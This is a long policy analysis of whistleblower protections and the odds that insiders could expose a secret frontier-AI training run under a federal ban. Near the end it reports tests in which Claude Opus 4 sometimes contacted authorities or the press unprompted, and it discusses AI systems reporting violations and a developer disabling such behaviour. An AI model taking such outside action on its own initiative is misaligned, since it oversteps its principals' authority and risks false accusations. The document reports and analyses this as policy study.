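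The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about the dismissed chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. An engineer whose tests show that a model can plan a devastating cyberattack should meet that standard. If the engineer instead believes that superintelligence will eventually kill everyone, the harm is severe enough, but it would be hard to show that it is likely or will happen soon. Bullock and Arnold expect that the Act wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

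Workers can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They can also report to a supervisor, or to a colleague who they reasonably believe has the power to investigate. This avoids the problem in the SEC's programme, where Dodd-Frank doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer. The Act doesn't protect workers who go to a journalist or a campaign group.

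#### Proving retaliation

If the Labor Department hadn't made a final decision on a complaint within 180 days, the worker could take it to federal court and ask for a jury.

A worker has to show that the report was a *contributing factor* in the punishment, though not necessarily the main reason. The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. The Act borrows this test from a law that protects airline workers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, uses the same test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that whistleblowers under that law don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

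The test matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If the Act had been in force and had covered her objections, she would have had to show only that they played some part in the decision. OpenAI would then have needed strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

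A worker who wins gets reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't force the worker into arbitration, a private process that keeps disputes out of court.

The Act pays no reward, so an insider whose employer doesn't retaliate gets nothing for reporting, however valuable the information.

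### What a ban would fix and what it wouldn't

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit organisation that supports AI insiders, wants Congress to pass the Act but has found many gaps in it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose these amendments, among others:

| Gap | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|
| Workers must report a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger | Delete those words, so that reporting the danger is enough |
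| Reports of violations of state AI laws | Protect them, including reports to state officials |
| Outside evaluators | Cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
| Unvested equity (shares the worker has not yet earned) | Count it in the doubled back pay |
| Visas | Treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable during the case |
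| No penalties for retaliation | Fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime |
| Confidentiality agreements that discourage reports | Forbid them, as the SEC's rules do |
| Refusing an illegal order, or helping a colleague report | Protect both |

A ban would make the first gap much less important. Gitau and colleagues fear that a whistleblower would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded badly. They also fear that a company could defend itself with any response, however superficial. They somewhat overstate the problem, since the Act requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But courts have never interpreted the phrase, and few insiders would want to be the first to test it. Under a ban, an insider who reported a secret training run would be reporting a federal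 crime, so the company's response wouldn't matter. The wording would still be a problem if a licensed model turned out to be dangerous and its developer had broken no rule.

The gap for state laws would also shrink, because the ban would be federal. Part of the gap for penalties would shrink too, because Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime, with up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues consider this too narrow to help most AI whistleblowers, who often report legal conduct, but it would cover a report of a secret training run. Congress should specify that the AI agency's inspectors count as law enforcement officers. The offence wouldn't cover retaliation for a report made only to a manager or to Congress.

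#### Evaluators

Outside evaluators may notice that a developer has hidden test results or misled a regulator. They usually work for a separate organisation, sometimes without payment from the developer. The Act would stop that organisation from dismissing an evaluator for reporting this. It apparently wouldn't stop the developer from cutting off the organisation's access to its models, and the evaluator and their colleagues could then lose their work.

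Narrow definitions have caused serious problems before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress had to amend the law in 2010 to fix this. Under an AI ban, Congress might not have time to correct a similar mistake before it mattered.

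#### Shares

Self-reported figures suggest that the median engineer at the AI developer Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If that engineer were paid half in equity and spent a year out of work after being dismissed, doubled back pay would be about $557,000 counting only salary, or $1.1 million counting equity too. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes equity that the worker had not yet earned.

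A ban would make the problem worse. If a court dissolved the developer, its shares could become worthless whether or not anyone had retaliated. The whistleblower would have no job to return to and would have to claim back pay from whatever assets the company had left. Retaliation law makes employers pay for the harm caused by retaliation, so it can't compensate a whistleblower for losses caused by enforcing the ban. Covering those losses would require a reward or public compensation for lost shares.

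#### Visas

A worker on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the Act, that worker might have to wait 180 days before going to court. Someone who had already moved their family abroad would gain little from winning two years later.

The proposed amendment would protect workers once they made a credible case that retaliation threatened their immigration status, without waiting for a final ruling. The Department of Homeland Security would have to decide quickly whether a worker's evidence was credible, and an administration that opposed the ban might be slow to do so.

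#### Refusing to take part

The Act protects only people who give information or help with an investigation. It would not protect an engineer who refuses an assignment to a secret training run but reports nothing, and a ban would make this gap more serious. Some states already protect workers who refuse to break the law, but a federal ban should protect them everywhere. If enough engineers could safely refuse, a developer might not be able to staff the run.

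Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, raise a related problem for safety researchers, whose job is to find and report risks. An employer may argue that a researcher who warned a manager was just doing their job and so isn't a whistleblower. The Act has no such exception, but Ganz and Koch recommend that it explicitly rule one out.

They also took part in the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, but the two documents, both from July 2026, disagree about whether to protect insiders who go public. The analysis recommends protecting them if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The guide advises against this protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Under a ban, publicity could help if the agency ignored a report, but it would also warn the developer to hide the model. A cautious compromise would protect insiders who go public only if they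 had first reported to both the agency and Congress and waited a few days for either to act.

#### A deadline that's easy to miss

Gitau and colleagues count the time limits as one of the Act's strengths. A worker can sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. They assume that the later of the first two deadlines applies, although the bill's wording doesn't make this clear.

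The more serious problem is the deadline for the Labor Department complaint, which workers must file before they can sue. The Act handles these complaints under the procedures for airline workers, which set a 90-day deadline. A worker who complained on day 100 would probably also lose the right to sue, even though the six-year limit had not passed. Congress could fix this by setting a longer deadline for the complaint or letting workers go straight to court.

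The airline procedures also have the advantage of letting the Labor Department order an employer to take a worker back as soon as it finds reasonable cause, even while the employer contests the decision. Courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the AI bill should explicitly authorize judges to enforce them.

### Three attempts to pass something similar

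In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. This gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November, so the amendment's fate was undecided. So was the fate of the chip-smuggling bill, which has its own protections against retaliation.

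The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, copies most of Grassley's bill in its whistleblower section, including the doubled back pay and the ban on waivers. But it leaves out reports of security weaknesses and defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law.

The draft may still protect people who report dangers, though it seems at first to drop that protection. It also protects disclosures and conduct covered by two paragraphs of the law on federal employees. Those paragraphs cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has failed to respond to it. They also protect federal employees who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague with a complaint. If courts applied these paragraphs to private workers, the draft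 would close three of the gaps in Grassley's bill. An employer would object that they were written for the civil service and make little sense in a private company. Copying the protections into the AI bill in full would be safer.

The sponsors left the whistleblower section out of the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill they introduced in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) does create a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. An employee could use it, but would have no new protection if the employer found out.

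The channel would also be a poor fit for reports of secret training. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over it, and a model's deception of its own developer, but not unregistered training. Officials must review every report from a developer but "may" review a report from the public, so they could legally leave an engineer's report unread.

The FRONTIER Act and Grassley's protections would be much more useful together. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, without warning the developer first if there is no time. An insider could supply the evidence for such an order, and Grassley's bill would protect the insider's job. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI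 models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). An amendment could also restore the whistleblower section.

### Protection that already exists

Until Congress acts, an insider's rights depend mainly on the state where they work. California matters most because many of the largest AI developers are based there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or inside the company. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, another California law treats the punishment as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

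California's AI safety law, SB 53, added protection for some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few specified ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI gives the example of a researcher who reports that a model offers expert help with conventional bombs. SB 53 might not protect that researcher, even if the bombs could kill more than 50 people.

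The law's other weakness is that it covers few workers. An early version would have protected employees and contractors at frontier AI companies generally, but the final version covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. If three of the 30 people who knew about a secret training run had safety jobs, SB 53 would protect only those three, leaving out the engineers who ran the chips.

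Under a federal ban, this criticism would mostly no longer apply in California. Secret training would be illegal, so section 1102.5 would protect all 30 if they were employees there. SB 53 would still matter for dangerous but legal work.

New York protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects those who refuse to take part in such activity. A worker normally has to try to tell the employer before going to the government. That would be a bad rule for a secret training run, but the worker can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employer would probably destroy evidence.

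Illinois's general whistleblower law protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. It covers more workers and a wider range of dangers than California's AI law.

| Law or bill | Status | Workers protected | Protects reports of legal but dangerous work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senate and House bills | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the response was inadequate |
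| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Employees and contractors | Possibly |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | None | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | Employees | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Employees with safety roles | Yes, for some catastrophic risks |
| New York | In force | Employees and individual contractors | Yes |
| Illinois | In force | Employees | Yes |

A developer could avoid these states by training its model elsewhere, for example in Texas, which has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Texas courts protect workers fired solely for refusing to commit a crime, but generally not those fired for reporting someone else's crime. A technician who reported a secret training run at a Texas data centre could therefore lose their job and have no claim under state law. This is the best argument for putting whistleblower protection in the ban itself.

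The federal bills could also weaken state protections. The Great American AI Act draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and a developer might argue that these include SB 53's whistleblower rules. General laws such as section 1102.5 would still apply. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it doesn't list retaliation.

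#### Federal contractors

Federal law may already protect some AI employees who report dangers. One law protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, and Gitau and colleagues cite it as a model for covering outside evaluators. That law and a similar one for defence contractors cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several leading AI developers have defence contracts, so their employees would apparently be protected today if they reported such a danger to an inspector general or a member of Congress. A developer might argue that the danger must relate to the contract, and neither law would cover a company without federal money.

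These protections could become more useful if contractors had to report more to the government. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would have the Secretary of Defense create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). An employee who knew that a company's report was false could then point to a specific breach.

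### Trade secrets

The best evidence of a secret training run is also likely to be a trade secret. Logs record how many chips a developer used and for how long, and design documents describe how the model works. Anyone who wrongfully discloses them can be sued or even charged with a crime.

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal, so a relator can attach logs to a sealed complaint.

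LawAI points out that insiders get no immunity for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A ban would fix this problem for secret training runs, and would also fix the problem with the Act's "appropriately respond" wording. An engineer could give the agency the logs of a suspected run and be immune even if the run turned out to be legal.

The immunity covers disclosing secrets but not every way of getting them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal computer-crime law by misusing files they are allowed to open. An engineer who copies logs from their own project is therefore in a much better legal position than one who borrows a colleague's password. How an engineer gets the evidence also matters under Grassley's bill, which protects only "lawful" acts of reporting.

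Immunity also doesn't prevent a lawsuit from starting. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer, saying that he wanted to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court didn't yet know what was in the documents or how the employee meant to use them. An insider with a good defence might still have to pay for months of litigation before a judge accepted it.

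A developer could also sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, because the immunity covers only trade-secret law. Grassley's bill would stop such an agreement from overriding a worker's rights, but it doesn't expressly forbid employers from writing one. An engineer might never learn that the agreement was unenforceable, which is another reason for a ban to include its own version of the SEC's rule.

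Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. LawAI warns that an overly broad whistleblower law could let a rival obtain a model's weights by hiring away an employee who takes them along. A ban could avoid this by giving people immunity from trade-secret and contract claims when they confidentially give the agency information they were allowed to see at work. The immunity would not cover sharing the weights, because an inspector can establish from the logs and the chips that a training run took place, and another copy of a banned model would add to the danger.

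## Could insiders reveal a secret training run?

Rewards, immunity and job protection help only if somebody who knows about a secret training run can expose it in time. The argument that insiders could do so has five premises:

1. Enough people know about the training run.
2. They recognise that it breaks the law.
3. At least one of them is willing to report it.
4. The report reaches the agency with evidence that the agency can use.
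5. The agency acts before the training ends.

The argument depends on all five being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it were true, the chance of all five would be 33 per cent.

### Who would know, and what they would understand

Leading AI models have so far taken hundreds of people to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors named in developers' papers on three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers don't all define a contributor the same way, and the lists probably leave out people outside the research team, such as data-centre staff and suppliers, who could notice a secret project.

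But a company breaking the law would have a reason to keep its team small, unlike the developers of those models. The earlier example, in which 30 people know what the training run is and 170 others see only that something unusual is going on, may be more realistic than the credits of a commercial model. Large secret projects can also hide their purpose from most of their workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not learn its purpose until the bombing of Hiroshima.

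People who see only a fragment of the wrongdoing rarely become famous whistleblowers. In at least 90 per cent of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower knew its general nature and scale. So it would be a mistake to count the 170 as full witnesses.

Even the engineers may be unsure whether a model is dangerous because, as Beri and Baker point out, this can be hard to tell before anyone has used it. They suggest a whistleblower office should advise people on whether they have reasonable cause to report.

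A licensing system would give insiders a simpler way to recognise a secret training run. Congress could require developers to show a licence number to everyone who works on a large run, and the licensing agency could let anyone check the number online. A technician who didn't understand the model could still notice that the number was missing, or that it belonged to a different site.

### The chance that somebody reports

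Suppose that each person who knows about the training run has a chance *p* of reporting it in any given year, and that each decides independently. If *n* people know for *t* years, then

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

The term 1 − *p* is the chance that one person stays silent for a year. Raising it to the power *nt* gives the chance that everyone stays silent the whole time. For a three-month training run, *t* is 0.25.

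| People who know | Chance of a report if *p* is 1% | Chance of a report if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7% | 32% |
| 200 | 40% | 92% |

If only 30 people know, the company will probably avoid a report even if each has a 5 per cent chance of making one each year. The 92 per cent figure assumes that all 200 people understand what they are seeing, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

The chance of a report depends as much on how long people know about the plan as on how many know. Before training starts, a company has to recruit a team, obtain chips and run smaller experiments. If the 30 people know about the plan for a full year, the chance of a report at *p* = 1 per cent rises from 7 to 26 per cent. This is another reason to reward tips about preparations.

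Nobody has measured *p* for AI researchers. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated a similar figure from three secrets that came out, in order to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have been exposed long ago. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated the chance per person from that.

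| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

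These figures are far below 1 per cent. At the FBI rate, the chance that one of 200 people would report a three-month training run is about 1.2 per cent. At the PRISM rate, it is about 1 in 5,000.

But these estimates are very rough. Grimes counted whole institutions, including all 30,000 employees of the NSA, because he wanted his assumptions to favour the conspirators. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the size of an institution has little to do with how many people could expose a secret inside it. The FBI laboratory, for example, had 28 agents who analysed hair samples. If only those 28 had known, the same method would give each person a yearly chance of about 0.4 per cent of exposing the secret, and the chance that one of 200 people would report the training run would be about 20 per cent.

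Another flaw makes the estimates too high. Grimes used only secrets that were exposed, and, as Hagen notes, nobody can count the ones that weren't. The other flaw makes the estimates too low, and there's no way to tell which error is larger.

Grimes's formula has a further problem over short periods because it treats the yearly probability of a leak as a yearly rate. Its estimate of the chance of exposure within three months can therefore never exceed 22 per cent, however many people know. The simple model above has no such limit. In a reader comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) identified a different error, which affects only Grimes's results for groups that change in size.

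Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. By Grimes's figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent chance of exposure. A training run might need just three months. Hagen also draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets had not taken part in them. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed fraud that other people had committed at the FBI laboratory. An AI agency should therefore pay attention to people who work near a secret project, such as colleagues on other teams who notice that their chips are missing.

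#### When people don't decide independently

A later version of Grimes's model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), explicitly assumes that leaks are independent and that the process is "memoryless", meaning people who have kept a secret for years are as likely to reveal it tomorrow as they were on the first day. Neither assumption suits a team that a company has chosen for its loyalty.

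Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company has hired only people who will never talk, and that otherwise each person has a 10 per cent chance of reporting each year. The average yearly chance per person is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 200 people reports within three months falls from 92 to 50 per cent. Hiring another thousand people in the same way wouldn't raise that chance, because if the first 200 would never talk, the new people wouldn't either.

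When people watch one another, they also tend to stay silent. An engineer who would otherwise confide in a colleague will hesitate if the colleague might tell the boss, and firing one person can frighten a whole team into silence.

Doubts can also spread among colleagues. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the 2024 open letter about the right to warn the public, and some of them might not have spoken up alone.

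### How long real secrets have lasted

Israel began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona in the late 1950s. American officials soon suspected it was for weapons, but the public knew few details until October 1986, when the *Sunday Times* published the account and photographs of Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there. The newspaper reported that about 150 of the site's 2,700 workers could enter the underground plant that produced plutonium for bombs. If 150 people knew for 20 years before one of them went public, each person's chance of doing so was about 0.03 per cent a year, close to Grimes's figure for the FBI.

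Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison, while Israel kept its weapons. He had also waited until he left his job to speak out, which would usually be too late to stop a training run. That delay may be unusual, since at least 77 per cent of whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported while still working for the organisation.

The Soviet Union kept a larger secret after signing the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. It expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly did civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade.

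Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first senior insider to reach the West, defecting to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a similar programme until he visited their old sites in 1991. An AI engineer who thinks that rival companies or countries are cheating could justify staying silent in the same way.

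In Volkswagen's case, by contrast, physical evidence came first and helped to make an insider talk. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. No insider told American regulators for almost seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road and in 2014 published results that the company couldn't explain. Regulators kept asking questions, and in August 2015 an employee defied his supervisors and told California officials about the cheating.

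Sometimes no insider talks. The FBI began COINTELPRO, a secret campaign to disrupt political groups, in 1956. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts that the campaign became public in 1971, after activists stole documents from an FBI office and gave them to the press.

All of these secrets lasted much longer than three months. But the cases are all famous, and a secret exposed within weeks is less likely to become famous, so they probably make secrecy look easier than it is. The insiders also had little to gain by talking. Vanunu had no safe agency to approach, and Soviet scientists had no practical way to contact a foreign inspector. The cases are therefore a better guide to what happens without rewards and protection than to what a well-designed programme could achieve.

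### Making it a duty to report

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. He proposed that a treaty abolishing them should rely partly on ordinary citizens, an idea he called *societal verification*. Every country would pass a law giving its citizens the right and duty to report breaches of the treaty to an international body.

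A scientist who reports a secret weapons project to foreigners normally looks like a traitor, but under Rotblat's proposal the scientist would be obeying their own country's law. A government that planned to cheat could pass the law and then punish anyone who obeyed it, so citizens would also need a safe way to reach the international body.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, would similarly protect people who report unmonitored training runs, undeclared chips or banned research. It suggests that insiders may come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves. It also notes that other countries may see rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

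A leader who asks for reports of misconduct can get them even in a secretive organisation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) gives the example of James Schlesinger, who as CIA director in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages and described break-ins and spying on Americans. But Schlesinger was asking about other people's projects, mostly past ones, and a chief executive who had ordered a secret training run would not ask employees to report it.

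Congress could include a duty to report in a ban statute, which would give a hesitant engineer an honourable excuse to speak. But punishing late reports, like setting a deadline for immunity, would give anyone who had already waited too long a reason to stay silent.

### Whistleblowers as one of six layers

Baker and colleagues consider how countries could verify an agreement covering projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which is about the scale of the earlier example. They describe six "layers" of verification:

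- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

The first three still need years of research and engineering, while the other three need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also estimates that countries could set up whistleblower programmes within a year.

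Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower programme in which a developer would regularly send its staff to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody could identify an informant by how long they stayed. Inspectors could also show employees what the developer had declared about their work. An engineer who knew of no violation could still notice that the developer had declared 1,000 chips for a job that used 3,000.

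Such visits are most useful when inspectors already know whom to invite. A hidden team wouldn't be on the developer's list, although inspectors might notice that some well-known researchers were missing from it.

In principle, each layer of verification could verify compliance by itself, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear" because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A government or company might use only a small, vetted group, keep it under surveillance, and divide the work so that few people saw the whole project. Baker and colleagues don't know whether rewards, training and asylum would be enough to overcome these precautions.

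Their case for combining whistleblowing with technical checks is more convincing. Defeating a chip's security or falsifying a sensor's readings takes specialists, and each of them could report the violation. A whistleblower programme therefore makes technical checks harder to cheat, even if it seldom catches a project by itself.

Scher is more optimistic about insiders. He compares 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective at detecting secret projects. He also thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. His ranking is an informal judgement, and even the most effective methods may miss most secret projects.

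### Chips, power and a credible tip

A tip doesn't have to prove a violation if physical evidence can support it. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs and confirmed some of the travel plans it described. The Supreme Court held that the letter and the confirmed details together justified a search warrant. An anonymous tip about a training run could work the same way if it named a building and inspectors confirmed that the building held thousands of chips.

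*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how international inspectors already use tips to look for secret nuclear sites. They receive information from national intelligence agencies, compare it with what they know, and then investigate the suspected site.

Physical signs are less useful without a tip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the largest data centres stand out in satellite images because of their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Sales records help too. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 78 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are.

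Suppose that one of 1,000 data centres of about the right size is hiding a banned training run. A pattern of electricity use that appears in 90 per cent of banned runs and at 5 per cent of lawful sites would flag about 51 sites, each with about a 2 per cent chance of being the right one. Then someone names one of the flagged sites, and such a tip is 50 times as likely for a site hiding a banned run as for a lawful one. The chance for that site rises to about 47 per cent, which is enough to justify an inspection. These figures are invented, but they show how two weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case.

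Inspectors may be able to tell whether chips are training a model without seeing the model itself. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that uses fluctuations in power to distinguish training from *inference*, which is running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. Inspectors can repeat the test throughout a long run while keeping the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit. The method would be useful when an insider reports that a company is doing a different kind of work from what it declared, but someone would first have to install a suitable meter at the site.

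Tips and physical signs can also both fail at the same site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites are harder to see and employ fewer people. Enforcers would therefore have the fewest potential whistleblowers at the sites where they most need one.

#### Acting before day 90

An early report can still achieve nothing if the people who receive it don't act. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet government in private, but Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

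Even a willing agency needs time to check a tip and enter the building. If that takes 30 days, only reports from the first 60 days of a 90-day run can stop the training. With 200 people and *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of a report in time falls from 40 to 28 per cent. If the agency takes 60 days, the chance is 15 per cent. Cutting the delay from 60 days to 30 would raise the chance nearly as much as doubling the number of people who know.

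The agency also has to secure the evidence before it disappears. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi destroyed documents as the American investigation progressed. An insider who can tell the agency where a company keeps its logs and backups may therefore be more useful than one who can describe the model in detail.

### Government and foreign projects

If the US government ran the secret project, the AI agency and the project would both answer to the president. Employees with security clearances could go to prison for giving classified information to a journalist or a campaign group. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed PRISM, fled the country, and the Justice Department charged him under the Espionage Act.

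Congress could provide a safer route. Since 1998, employees of intelligence agencies have been able to take urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside government. A ban statute could let anyone on a classified AI project go straight to a named committee. The committee could question officials and threaten the project's funding, though it couldn't switch off the chips.

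Foreign projects are harder to reach. American employment law can't protect a worker in a foreign government's laboratory, and the worker's family may be in danger. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Even if a worker came forward, a US court usually couldn't stop the training, so the report would be useful mainly to diplomats, intelligence agencies or the inspectors of a future treaty.

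*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. AI will make technical spying cheap, but it will also flood intelligence agencies with noise and disinformation, and a person inside a project can help them tell what is true. The CIA recruits spies, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The article also warns that security services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources, which would make the sources harder to protect.

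### When AI does the research

AI developers are trying to automate the work of their own researchers, which could remove many of the people who might report a violation. Suppose AI systems replace 25 of the 30 people who understand the secret training run. At *p* = 1 per cent, the chance that at least one person reports it within three months falls from 7 to about 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, it falls from 32 to 6 per cent. The remaining five would probably include the executives who ordered the project and have the most to lose.

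According to Scher, secret AI research now needs both experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems can do the research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Technicians and suppliers might therefore become the most important witnesses, although they are least able to tell what the chips are doing. It would then matter even more that they have a licence number they can check.

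AI systems that work on a secret training run might report it themselves. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing when researchers gave it access to email and told it to act boldly.

Developers have since discouraged models from reporting misconduct on their own initiative. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be acceptable in principle, after the model had tried other options. But it told Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation for now, because the model's judgement isn't good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. Anthropic still wants Claude to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately, partly because such attempts have traditionally needed many people's cooperation. In a 2025 version of its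 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI listed whistleblowing among the goals that a model should not pursue on its own initiative.

False alarms are a good reason to be cautious about having AI systems report violations. If AI systems carried out ten million large computing jobs a year and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the agency would receive 1,000 false reports a year. A model may also be unable to tell whether a project has a licence, and a user could try to trick it into accusing a rival.

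A ban could authorise a narrower kind of reporting by AI systems. When someone asked an AI system to help with a training run above the threshold, the system could ask for the licence number and check it with the agency. If the number was invalid, the system would refuse to help and send the agency a short notice, without revealing the code or data. The agency would treat the notice like any other tip and look for independent evidence.

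Baker and colleagues briefly suggest something like this for automated AI engineers. Developers would have to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that countries agree on models that will not help anyone break a treaty, and that inspectors repeat parts of the training to check that developers have complied.

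A developer that controls its own model could remove this behaviour or never train the model to do it. Baker and colleagues reply that people would have to decide to do this and carry it out, and any of them could report it. That is an obstacle for a large company, where many engineers work on how a model behaves, but it would be a much smaller one for a team of five.
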